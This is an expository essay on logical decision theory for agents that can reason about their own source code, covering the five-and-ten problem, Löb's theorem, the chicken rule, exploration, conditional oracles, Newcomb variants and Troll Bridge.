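Benson-Tilsen identifies what an agent must know about itself to fall into this trap. In his model, the agent goes through the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, records the first one it can prove, and takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose that the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and that ties go to the $10. His theorem then implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when it tries 0 first for the $10 and a higher payoff first for the $5. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get 0", so it would record the 0 and take the $5. A proof that it won't take the $10 would therefore lead it not to take the $10. If the agent can prove this implication, then by Löb's theorem it can also prove that it won't take the $10. It can prove the implication only if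 it knows its own search order, so in this case knowing that order leaves it $5 worse off.

The same problem arises outside arithmetic. The proof of Löb's theorem uses only a few properties of "has a proof", and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that "the agent knows" and "the agent believes" have the same properties in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Those logics become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. For example, a logic of knowledge normally includes the principle that whatever the agent knows is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent would then know every statement, including contradictions.

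### No value or every value

When an agent is certain that it will not take an action a, P(a) = 0 and ordinary probabilities conditional on a are undefined. The agent can still be certain of every material implication from a, because it is certain that a is false. For example, the agent that leaves the $10 can be certain of "if I take the $10, I get $10", "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars". These certainties cannot all become conditional probabilities, because the probabilities of three incompatible payoffs would then add up to 3. A proved implication therefore does not establish a conditional probability when P(a) = 0.

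Proof-based agents can still work well in the right conditions. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent takes the action its proof is about, so the "if" part comes true and the implication cannot hold merely by default. The five-and-ten agent instead takes the $5 because of an implication about taking the $10, so that implication is never tested.

Soares and Fallenstein explain what this protection requires. If the twin-dilemma agent found a proof that it does not defect, it would also have a proof of "if I defect, I get 3", because anything follows from a falsehood. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the search finds no proof of that conditional, so it cannot find a proof that the agent does not defect either. A proof that the agent cooperates does exist, since one can write out every step of its run, but it is too long for the search to reach. Raising the search limit doesn't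 change this, because the run gets longer too.

The protection disappears when the output is easy to prove. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same method to a program that always outputs "Low", where High would pay 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the program outputs neither High nor Medium, so it also proves that each of them would pay 3. The method may therefore recommend Medium. A program with a constant output arguably isn't choosing, but the example still matters because a logically omniscient agent also sees its own program as something with one output that it already knows.

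This weakens the case that proof-based decision theory has found a better conditional. The theory gives good answers while the agent cannot prove what it will do, but such an agent could also assign each output a positive probability and use the ratio formula. Once the agent can deduce its action, both methods fail. Benson-Tilsen accordingly treats conditioning on a statement of probability 0 as the probabilistic form of the spurious-proof problem. The proof-based agent still has the advantage of not needing probabilities for its own outputs, since it is far from obvious how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts. But only an agent that is not logically omniscient can use this advantage.

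Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent could also avoid the problem by asking instead which of several other programs would do best in its place in the world program. This works in the five-and-ten problem, since a program that takes the $10 gets $10. Demski and Garrabrant think the problem looks easy to an outsider because comparing different agents in the same situation already separates the agent from the world, so that another can take its place. In the twin dilemma, however, somebody has to decide whether to replace one program or both. Benson-Tilsen keeps the original, harder question because he wants to study agents that can recognise their own copies by logical deduction.

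### Should a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Some philosophers would say that the agent's mistake was to have a belief about its own choice. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) discusses two versions of the view, which Wlodek Rabinowicz had distinguished. On the weak version, a deliberating agent does not give any of its options probability 0 or 1. On the strong version, it gives its options no probabilities at all. The weak version would suit the reduction claim perfectly, because every ratio would then be defined. But Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend something like the strong version, which leaves the ratios with no numerator or denominator.

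Levi's argument is about betting. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, and someone offers it a bet that pays $10 if it chooses a. The agent should accept any price below $10, because it controls its choice and can make a sure profit by buying the bet and choosing a. If betting odds measure belief, the agent must already be certain that it will choose a. Then b is not a serious possibility, so the agent has only one option and the rules of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has probabilities for its options. He thinks such probabilities would be useless in deliberation, though not incoherent, and Spohn agrees that they would be useless there.

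Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, disputes these arguments. He argues that if offering a bet changes how likely the agent is to act, the bet is a poor measure of what the agent believed, but the agent may still have believed something. James Joyce gives a similar reply in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002). Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), adds that the strong version, if true, would threaten the ratio formula and much else in Bayesian theory, because probabilities would be missing every time someone deliberates. Anyone who wants to reduce logical conditioning to the ratio formula therefore has a decisive reason not to rely on Levi and Spohn.

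Supporters of the strong version can answer that conditional probability does not have to be defined by the ratio. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote Frank Ramsey's remark from 1929 that one can have a degree of belief in q given p "without a definite degree of belief in p". Ramsey also distinguished this conditional belief from a degree of belief in the material implication. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price suggest that the missing probabilities may be as harmless as the gaps whenever someone updates their beliefs. This would help in the five-and-ten problem if the agent starts out believing that it gets $10 given that it takes the $10. But the agent could no longer derive that belief from its unconditional probabilities, so something else would have to justify it.

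Joyce allows deliberating agents to have probabilities for their own acts, and he regards these beliefs as self-fulfilling. On his account, an agent grows more confident that it will choose an act as the act comes to look better, and deliberation normally ends in certainty. Such an agent would give each option some probability along the way, so it could use the ratio formula until the end. An agent that has deduced its output from its source code is certain from the start. Joyce also insists that an act's probability must play no part in calculating its expected utility. His causal theory can follow this rule, but the ratio formula divides by the act's probability. Joyce's agent would abandon the self-fulfilling belief "I take the $5" on seeing that the $10 is worth more. The EDT agent has no estimate of the $10's value that could prompt it to do so.

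Joyce also holds that deliberating agents may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. Liu and Price argue that this brings him close to Levi, and that Joyce and Levi differ mainly over whether to call an intention a kind of belief. Either way, a logically omniscient agent cannot ignore a theorem about its own output.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that one can be sure what one will decide and still have to decide it. In one example, someone pays neuroscientists to make sure that they decide to take a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning they decide not to go, though they remain confident that the scientists will succeed, and at 7:30 they change their mind and go. The walk still depended on their decision, even though it was certain. This is a good answer to the claim that a deterministic algorithm cannot really choose, but it doesn't supply the missing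 conditional probability. Hieronymi says that a person can settle a question without seriously entertaining the alternative, as one does in working out that twice two is four, but an agent that maximises expected utility has to evaluate the alternative. In Hieronymi's examples, people also predict what they have good reason to do anyway, whereas the prediction "I take the $5" creates the only reason for acting on it.

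Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes a middle position that fits the five-and-ten problem better. She compares two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. One keeps only 30% of their exercise resolutions, and the other needs to win a place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner would be wrong to treat their willpower like a lottery draw, because sticking to the training is up to them. The EDT agent that leaves the $10 makes a similar mistake by treating its output as a settled fact, when the output depends on the calculation it is doing.

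To avoid that mistake, an agent that knows its algorithm must have no view about its output. That is possible only if it fails to draw a conclusion from things it is certain of, and so is no longer logically omniscient, or if its output is something it cannot deduce. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that a free agent's action may sometimes be impossible to predict, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent does nothing at random. Contrary is unpredictable in this way relative to its own probabilities. The chicken rule, which requires an agent to take any action it has proved it will not take, makes an agent that is trying to choose well unpredictable in the same way.

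## Can the conditional probabilities of actions never taken be restored?

An agent that has deduced its own action still needs values for the actions it has ruled out, but the ratio formula doesn't define probabilities conditional on actions with probability zero. The agent can keep the formula applicable by never becoming certain of its choice, or it can get its conditional probabilities from something other than the ratio of two ordinary probabilities. Both methods supply the missing conditional probabilities, but these may not be the ones a logical decision theorist wants.

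### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed the chicken rule, and Vladimir Slepnev built it into a full decision procedure in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent, A, knows its own text and the text of the world program, U. It reasons in a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, and can ask a halting oracle whether S proves a given statement. It then takes three steps:

1. If S proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a immediately.
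2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u".
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, U calls A once to fill the boxes and again to pay out. The text of U is enough to prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Suppose S also proved a spurious implication, "if A one-boxes, it gets $42". Together, the two implications about one-boxing would prove that A does not one-box. Step 1 would then make A one-box, so S would have proved something false. So if S proves only truths, A finds only the genuine payoffs and takes one box.

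*Troll Bridge* gives a version for agents that use probabilities, in which the agent does a if P(a) = 0. Suppose P gives probability 0 only to statements S refutes. If P(a) were 0, S would have refuted a, the agent would do a, and S would again have proved a falsehood. So if S proves only truths, every action has positive probability. The agent is also certain of the implications S proves, so the ratio formula gives P($1,000,000 | one-box) = 1 and P($1,000 | two-box) = 1. Under these assumptions, ordinary conditioning agrees with proof-based reasoning wherever S can prove what follows from an action.

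The assumptions are strong, though. S must be unable to prove what the agent does. No ordinary program that halts meets this condition, so Slepnev's agent needs an oracle. P must also be less than perfectly accurate about the agent. In the five-and-ten problem, if P(take the $5) were 0, the agent would take the $5 and P would be wrong. If it were positive, the agent would take the $10, and a perfectly accurate P would have given the $5 probability 0. Benson-Tilsen adds that the rule may not carry over fully to the self-describing probabilities of Christiano and co-authors, where it may force only an infinitesimal probability, above 0 but smaller than every positive fraction.

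Benson-Tilsen also dislikes the rule because the agent deliberately undermines its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. But he proves that an agent in his model can guarantee the best result, whatever the payoffs turn out to be, only by trying the highest possible payoff first for every action. Such an agent follows the chicken rule implicitly. If it proved that it would not take an action, it could also prove that the action yields the maximum payoff, so it would take the action.

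If an agent of this kind in fact takes one box, the positive probability of two-boxing falls on worlds where step 1 fired or S proved a wrong payoff. Conditioning on two-boxing therefore means supposing that S has gone wrong. This is harmless in Slepnev's problem, where the payoffs follow from the text of U alone, but it causes trouble when something else in the world depends on whether arithmetic is consistent.

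### Random exploration

A natural extension of the chicken rule is to take any action whose probability falls below some small ε, since an agent has little experience of actions it rarely takes. *Troll Bridge* treats random exploration as closely related to this rule. An exploring agent takes each action with a small probability, using a source of randomness outside its beliefs.

Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why a learning agent might need to explore. A logical inductor gets its probabilities from a market in which small programs, called traders, bet on mathematical statements. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The bet moves the price, so the agent takes the $5. Because the bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, the market cancels it and returns the trader's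 money, and the trader makes the same bet in the next round.

If the agent sometimes takes the $10 at random, the trader eventually loses its money and the agent learns to take the $10 in nearly every round. The trader loses money only when the agent actually takes the $10, so it would not be enough to make the agent *believe* that each action had at least a small probability, as a commenter asked. A positive probability makes the ratio formula usable, but the agent may need experience to correct the formula's result.

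Exploration can be harmful if one of the actions is disastrous. An agent can explore less often as time goes on, but *density zero exploration* points out that the total amount of exploration must still be infinite. If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ in round n, the expected number of explorations over all time is only 1, and a wealthy enough trader can survive that much exploration. If the probability is 1/n instead, exploration still becomes rarer, but the expected total grows without limit.

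An agent can avoid zeros without exploring, but then its mistakes may persist. Cole Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) describes a successor to AIXI whose prior gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so the agent never divides by zero, even if it reads its own source code. In Wyeth's example of what can still go wrong, an excellent swimmer wants to reach another island but must first jump into the water, and could then choose to sink. If arriving is worth 1, drowning −10 and staying put 0, a swimmer who assigns a 20% chance to choosing to sink values the jump at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. The swimmer therefore stays on shore and never finds out that they would have swum. Wyeth had a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but later marked it as broken because the agent can underestimate actions it doesn't take.

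### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Karl Popper's approach to probability removes the division altogether. A Popper function assigns a number P(o | a) directly to each pair of statements, and unconditional probability is just probability given a tautology. For any a that is not contradictory or treated as such, the numbers P(· | a) follow the usual rules of probability, with P(a | a) = 1. A multiplication rule connects the different conditions. In the simplest case it is:

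P(a and o) = P(a) × P(o | a).

When P(a) is positive, one can divide by it and recover the ratio formula. When P(a) is 0, the rule becomes 0 = 0 × P(o | a), and any value of P(o | a) satisfies it.

An agent that is certain to take the $5 can therefore have a Popper function on which taking the $10 would surely get it $10, or one on which taking the $10 would surely get it nothing. The axioms don't favour the first. The problem is worse if the agent treats every theorem of arithmetic as a law of logic. If it can then refute "I take the $10", that statement counts as a contradiction, and a Popper function gives *every* statement probability 1 conditional on a contradiction. To get a useful answer, the agent must be willing to give up some of its arithmetic when it supposes that it takes the $10, and it needs a way to decide which part.

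Infinitesimals make the missing choice easier to see. The philosopher Vann McGee showed that Popper functions and ratios of infinitesimal probabilities can be translated into each other. Suppose taking the $10 has an infinitesimal probability. Taking it is worth $10 if all of that probability lies on worlds where the agent works normally, but −$10 if it all lies on worlds where a cosmic ray has done $20 of damage.

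### Conditional oracles

In 2018 Paul Christiano published a defence of EDT, and Jessica Taylor objected that it ignored the five-and-ten problem. Christiano addressed the objection in *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible* (2018), calling it an important argument for CDT that he had left out. Taylor, meanwhile, based a fix on the instability of the agent's bad belief in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*.

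The construction starts with a finite list of programs that always halt, output 0 or 1, and can query an oracle to compare conditional probabilities. The agent asks the oracle whether it is more likely to win given that it takes the $10 or given that it takes the $5, and takes the bill for which the oracle reports the higher probability. A *conditional oracle* is a complete list of answers to all possible queries. There are finitely many such lists, and the one the programs consult is drawn from a probability distribution D.

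Taylor calls D fully mixed if it gives every list of answers a positive probability. Some lists lead the agent to take the $10 and others the $5, so under a fully mixed D each action has positive probability. The ratio formula then determines which action gives the better chance of winning.

Taylor handles a D that gives some action probability 0 by approximating it with a sequence of fully mixed distributions D₁, D₂, …. For each Dₙ she finds a distribution of answers, Dₙ′, that is correct about Dₙ. If the Dₙ converge to D and the Dₙ′ converge to some D′, then D *leads to* D′. D also leads to any mixture of such limits. An acceptable distribution, which she calls reflective, must lead to itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists.

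This removes the bad solution to the five-and-ten problem. Suppose taking the $10 counts as a win and taking the $5 counts as a loss. Let D be the state in which the agent always takes the $5, and let Dₙ be a nearby state in which it takes the $10 with probability 1/n. For every n, the agent's probability of winning is 1 given that it takes the $10 and 0 given that it takes the $5, so the correct answer favours the $10. The limit of these correct answers is a state in which the agent always takes the $10, so D does not lead to itself.

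The same is true however one approaches D, and from any other starting state. In the only reflective state, the agent takes the $10 with probability 1. It never explores, and it estimates the value of taking the $5 from nearby states in which the oracle occasionally misleads it. Taylor compares this to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in game theory, where a strategy has to make sense even if players make mistakes with a tiny probability.

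Abram Demski welcomed the result. He argued that other reasonable ways of conditioning on events of probability 0 would probably involve limits too, since Popper functions can also be understood in terms of limits. He also thought the result showed that an agent can get some conditional beliefs right by reasoning alone. Such an agent can reliably pick up the $10 and still refuse to test a door that might hide a universe-destroying monster. But Demski didn't think infinitesimals alone would solve the problem, because it is far from obvious how to distribute them over logical statements.

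Taylor later found a serious flaw. Her agent compares only two actions, so she handled choices among more than two by splitting the agent in two. Suppose that the first part either takes 0 or passes control to the second, which chooses between ½ and 1. The second part should choose 1. But suppose that in the nearby distributions it chooses 1 with probability 1/n, and that the first part takes 0 in 90% of those cases. Given that the second part chooses 1, the expected payoff is then only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so it prefers ½. The first part also does better by passing control than by taking 0. In the limit, the first part always passes control and the second always chooses ½, because the first part might take 0 if the second chose 1, an event with probability 0. Queries with more than two possible answers could repair the three-action case, but Taylor still considered the flaw serious for decisions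 in several steps and for groups with a common goal.

### When a predictor misses the deviation

In the five-and-ten problem, nothing depends on whether anybody can foresee a deviation. In Newcomb's problem it matters a great deal. Suppose that the agent very occasionally does the opposite of what it intends, and that the predictor foresees the intention perfectly but not the deviation. The payoffs are:

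| Agent's intention | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, so the opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (deviation) |
| Both boxes, so the opaque box is empty | $0 (deviation) | $1,000 |

If the agent knows its intention, only one row is relevant. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either row, so ordinary conditioning favours two-boxing, however rare deviations are. The agent therefore intends to take both boxes and nearly always gets $1,000. If the predictor also foresees deviations, the opaque box is full exactly when the agent actually takes one box. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000 in both rows, so conditioning favours one-boxing again.

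Conditioning can also favour one-boxing with the first predictor, if the agent is unsure what it intends. If it gives each intention a probability of 50% and deviates 1% of the time, one-boxing is strong evidence that it intended to one-box, and the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. As the agent becomes more certain that it intends to one-box, two-boxing becomes weaker evidence of the other intention and is more likely to be a deviation. Two-boxing has the higher expected payoff once the agent's doubt about its intention is less than about a thousandth of its chance of deviating, and an agent that knows its algorithm and everything that follows from it has no such doubt.

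Garrabrant describes the same failure in a learning agent. The agent gets a reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the $5, but the predictor knows no more than the agent and can't foresee when it will explore. The agent learns to take the $10 almost every time and misses the larger reward. It would also learn to defect against a similar agent that tries to imitate it, because it gets 3 instead of 2 when it defects unexpectedly while the other cooperates.

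Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), prove that agents that learn a value for each action from experience can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. With the predictor who foresees only intentions, one-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent known to be a one-boxer would gain an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes.

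### When the causal and evidential values coincide

Demski had a more general argument that conditioning and causal surgery agree in such cases. It assumes that a causal graph represents the problem, that every action has positive probability, that the agent knows these probabilities, and that nothing else influences which action occurs. Cutting the arrows into the action makes a difference only if the agent would learn something new about the action's causes from the action itself, and here the agent already knows the only thing that influences it. The argument extends to actions with probability 0 if the missing conditional probabilities are defined as limits.

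Demski's "CDT" included theories that use logical counterfactuals, so this does support a form of the reduction claim. But under these assumptions both theories recommend taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the two operations agree, but not on the answers that logical decision theorists want. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* derives a similar agreement from a model of deliberation in which the tickle defence works.

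In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), Demski added an argument from learning. An agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who sees its move first, so it always gets 0. After each round it concludes that the other move would have scored 1. It therefore values each move at about ½ and turns down a sure ¼ to keep playing. An EDT agent expects 0 from either move and takes the ¼. Demski proposed that experience should not be able to correct an agent's counterfactuals systematically, as it could here. He acknowledged as a "major caveat" that the argument does not cover actions the agent never takes.

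Demski gave up the view in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), partly because all his arguments seemed to need positive probabilities. His example is a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes, a small one containing $100 and a large one that may contain $1,000. A perfect predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take it alone when it sees both boxes full. An agent that sees both full can therefore be certain that it will take only the large box. If it has a rule against doing anything it is too sure it will do, it must take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so the agent gets $100 instead of the $1,000 it could have had without the rule.

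### Recovering the dependence on the agent's output

By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, but to follow LDT it needs to know what happens when its algorithm reliably produces an output. *Predictable Exploration* (2017), also by Demski, therefore proposes exploring in a way that others can foresee. But if the agent can also foresee its exploration, it again becomes certain which action it will take. Demski avoids this by letting an early stage of a logical inductor make the choice. The exploration looks random at that stage, but a predictor that has reasoned for longer can work it out.

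The early stage would choose a policy, because an agent that predictably cooperates invites others to defect. A better policy to try is to cooperate slightly more often than one expects the other player to. Nobody knows how early the agent should choose, since at a very early stage it knows too little to choose well. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) similarly concludes from Bell and colleagues' result that agents in such environments should evaluate policies more directly instead of only learning a value for each action.

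Every method requires the predictor's forecast to vary with the agent's deviations. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested giving the agent a very low probability of acting at random. Slepnev replied that this solves Newcomb's problem if the two calls to the agent deviate together, but he doubted that it would work if they deviate independently. Conditional oracles can meet the requirement for an exact copy, because a predictor that runs the agent's program with the same oracle answers makes the same mistakes. If the predictor drew its own answers independently, it would not foresee the agent's rare deviations. With the chicken rule, the forecast and the action are linked because the text of U calls the agent's program twice. This needs no special theory of counterfactuals, but the problem has to include the predictor as a program that provably matches the agent.

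Meulemans and colleagues come closest to deriving the dependence instead of building it into each problem. Their agents start with a prior that favours simple universes. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so it gets more weight. They prove that under this prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, which may contain other agents. But the result doesn't determine how strong the link is in a particular problem. Suppose an agent and its twin have always cooperated, and the agent now considers defecting. Its prior gives some weight to universes in which both switch to defection and some to universes in which only one does. If the second kind has enough weight, an agent that uses ordinary conditioning will defect.

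## Can conditioning make an agent reject a good action whatever its prior beliefs?

The chicken rule keeps every action's probability above zero, but only by leaving open the possibility that the agent's own logic is unsound. Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which this possibility makes the agent's estimate of a good action badly wrong. The agent rejects the action however confident it was beforehand that the action was safe, even though the ratio formula is well defined throughout.

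Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents Eisenstat's results as a story. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for not crossing. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and an explosion is worth −10. The definition of a bad reason depends on the kind of agent. If the agent trusts Peano arithmetic, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including "crossing is a good idea", so an agent that relied on one could cross any bridge. Most people think Peano arithmetic is consistent, so an outsider would expect the bridge to hold.

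### An agent that needs a proof

In the first version, the agent looks for proofs of what each action pays, starting with the highest payoff:

```
World():
    if Agent() = cross:
        if Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction:
            return -10
        return 10
    return 0

Agent():
    for u in 10, 0:
        for a in cross, stay:
            if Peano arithmetic proves "if Agent() = a, then World() = u":
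                return a
    return stay
```

Both programs need a halting oracle to find out what Peano arithmetic proves. Because the agent tries the highest payoff first, it follows the chicken rule implicitly, which protects it from the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem.

Let E be the sentence "if Agent() = cross, then World() = −10". Peano arithmetic proves E as follows:

1. Suppose that E has a proof and that the agent crosses.
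2. The agent returns "cross" only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10 or a proof that crossing pays 0.
3. Combined with the proof of E, either of these gives crossing two different payoffs. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
4. It then also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", which holds by default. The agent looks for that proof first, so Peano arithmetic can work out that the agent crosses. It has now proved a contradiction.
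5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10. So if E has a proof, E is true.
6. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself. By Löb's theorem, it proves E.

Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem earlier, while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. Applying the theorem to the whole of E after dropping that assumption avoids the problem.

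The agent can easily prove that staying yields 0. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the agent finds no proof of anything better, so it stays.

Demski finds the agent's beliefs about crossing strange, but doesn't object to its decision. The bridge is safe only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that acts only on proofs could therefore never establish that the bridge is safe. Yet this agent is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when one would expect it to be unsure. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

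Eisenstat first used the example against a proposed definition of logical counterfactuals. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that comparing proof lengths could show what would really follow from an action. Roughly, if "a implies o" has a short proof, and "a implies not o" has only a much longer proof or none, then o is what would happen if the agent did a. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that can take a sure 5 or a risky action that pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. Peano arithmetic proves that the risky action would pay 0, but not that it would pay 10. The conjecture therefore implies that arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent took the risk.

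Limiting the agent to proofs of length n doesn't help. The proof that the risky action yields 0 grows only in proportion to log n, while any proof that it yields 10 must be longer than n, since the agent would have acted on a shorter one. Eisenstat also found a counterexample to the revised conjecture in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*.

The counterexample post attributes the problem to a single inference, from "the agent takes the action" to "its proof search must have succeeded". This inference runs from effect to cause, because the search causes the action. It is logically valid, but surgery on a causal graph would block it by cutting the link between the two. The post concludes that nobody yet has a good equivalent of that cut for logical facts.

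### The same refusal with probabilities

An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better, because it doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. Demski gives such an agent a logically omniscient probability function P. The agent then follows these rules in order:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility under ordinary conditioning, and stay if there is a tie.

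The first two rules are a version of the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge if rule 1 makes the agent cross.

Suppose again that E has a proof and the agent crosses. P gives E probability 1, so if P(cross) is positive, crossing has expected utility −10, and the agent would have stayed under rule 3. The agent must therefore have crossed under rule 1, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if E has a proof, E is true, and by Löb's theorem E has a proof.

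The agent is now certain of E. If its logic is sound, P(cross) is positive, and the ratio formula gives P(explosion | cross) = 1, so the agent stays.

The agent's prior confidence in its own logic doesn't affect the probability it gives to an explosion conditional on crossing. Once the agent is certain of E, it is certain that it crosses only if rule 1 applies. Let ε be the probability it gives to rule 1 applying, which is lower the more it trusts its logic. Then P(cross) = ε and P(cross and explosion) = ε, so P(explosion | cross) = ε/ε = 1, whether ε is one in ten or one in a trillion.

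If ε is the chance of an explosion, the usual calculation values crossing at 10(1 − ε) − 10ε = 10 − 20ε, which is positive for any ε below one half. If the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001, the same calculation would favor crossing unless the agent was more than about 99.99999% sure that the troll would act. The conditioning agent would still stay, because −0.000001 is less than 0 and the proof depends only on the order of the payoffs.

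This is why Demski considers the probabilistic version more damaging. Unlike the proof-based agent, the probabilistic agent has a way to take a calculated risk, but it never calculates the risk because it is certain of the worst outcome.

### Exploration and learning

An agent that explores at random would sometimes cross, but it could not learn this way that crossing is safe. Demski's troll punishes crossing for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea, and a coin toss is such a reason.

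The argument then works for each round of a repeated game. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 in this round and crosses anyway, it must be exploring or following the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

According to Demski, the agent doesn't have to be logically omniscient either. It only has to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. A logical inductor that explores might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each ordinary crossing, and then find the proof and stop crossing. Demski reports this result but omits its proof.

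One commenter questioned whether the argument carries over to limited reasoners. If "has a proof" means only that a proof exists, the agent may not have seen it and may cross because its estimate is favourable. If it means that the agent's own search will find a proof, the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski replied that a version of the theorem covers bounded searches but needs extra assumptions, because a limited search is not generally guaranteed to find the right proof.

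Whether an agent that learns only from rewards, without reasoning logically, crosses the bridge depends on its initial beliefs, whereas the logical agent refuses whatever its initial beliefs were. If the troll punishes exploration, a reward learner that starts out pessimistic about the bridge may never learn to cross. But one that starts out optimistic crosses from the beginning, gets 10 each time, and keeps crossing. A harsher troll could also punish anyone without a record of successful crossings, but then nobody could ever build up such a record, and staying at home would not be a mistake. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski therefore requires a true Troll Bridge problem to rule out crossing for every prior, while leaving the impression that the agent could simply cross and be fine.

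An agent might avoid this problem by being slightly careless about logic, for instance by not becoming fully certain of a statement when it finds a proof. Demski finds this unprincipled. Closer agreement with logic generally saves an agent from losing bets, so it would be odd if it also made the agent's decisions much worse.

### The smoking lesion and the reduction claim

Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT with the same structure as the cat parasite. In this story, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. An agent that simply conditions therefore refuses to smoke.

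| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A lesion | Unsound logic |
| What the fault makes the agent do | Smoke | Cross |
| Harm that comes with the fault | Cancer | An explosion |
| Why the agent abstains | Smoking is evidence of the lesion | Crossing implies that the logic is unsound |

Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". One reason to agree is that the tickle defence works much better in the original smoking lesion problem, where the smoker can notice the desire to smoke. The agent at the bridge has no comparable inner sign, because a sound logic cannot prove its own soundness. Demski has often defended EDT against objections of this kind, but says those defences do not work here.

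The comparison also supports Demski's view that proof-based decision theory is a form of EDT, since both fail at the same step for the same reason. Troll Bridge is therefore evidence for the reduction claim as it applies to this member of the LDT family.

This is a problem for the claim if logical conditioning is more like surgery on a graph. Suppose, as seems natural, that the soundness of the agent's logic is upstream of its output. An agent that sets its output to "cross" and cuts the incoming arrows keeps its old estimate of ε, so it values crossing at 10 − 20ε and crosses if ε is small. Under ordinary conditioning, the value of crossing is −10. The disagreement does not come from dividing by zero, because both actions have positive probability, and it does not come from updatelessness either.

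The graph is the weak point in this argument. Nobody has a method for deriving it or other logical graphs, so the figure of 10 − 20ε relies on an intuition about what would happen rather than a finished theory of logical conditioning. Someone who believes in the reduction can reject this intuition, but must then accept that the agent is right to expect an explosion.

### Counterfactuals that need not respect proofs

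Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* looks for a theory that lets the agent cross while still accepting every proof it finds. It starts from Eisenstat's idea that a theory of counterfactuals should perhaps work like the rules of probability, which determine which combinations of beliefs fit together but not how likely rain is. Such a theory would state a few conditions that any reasonable set of counterfactuals must meet, without singling out one correct set.

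Demski calls the most minimal version *permissive CDT*, where "CDT" covers any theory that uses counterfactuals, including logical ones. Its main axiom is that if the agent accepts the counterfactual "if I did a, o would happen" and does a, then o happens. The agent can therefore test a counterfactual by taking the action it describes. Any further axioms must be weak enough that two-boxing in Newcomb's problem can still be rational. The agent takes the action with the best counterfactual value. It has no chicken rule and no forced exploration, and it experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting.

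This agent can cross the bridge. The argument for E had to infer that if the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, any crossing would not be for a good reason. That inference fails because a permissive agent can have the proof and still give crossing a counterfactual value of 10.

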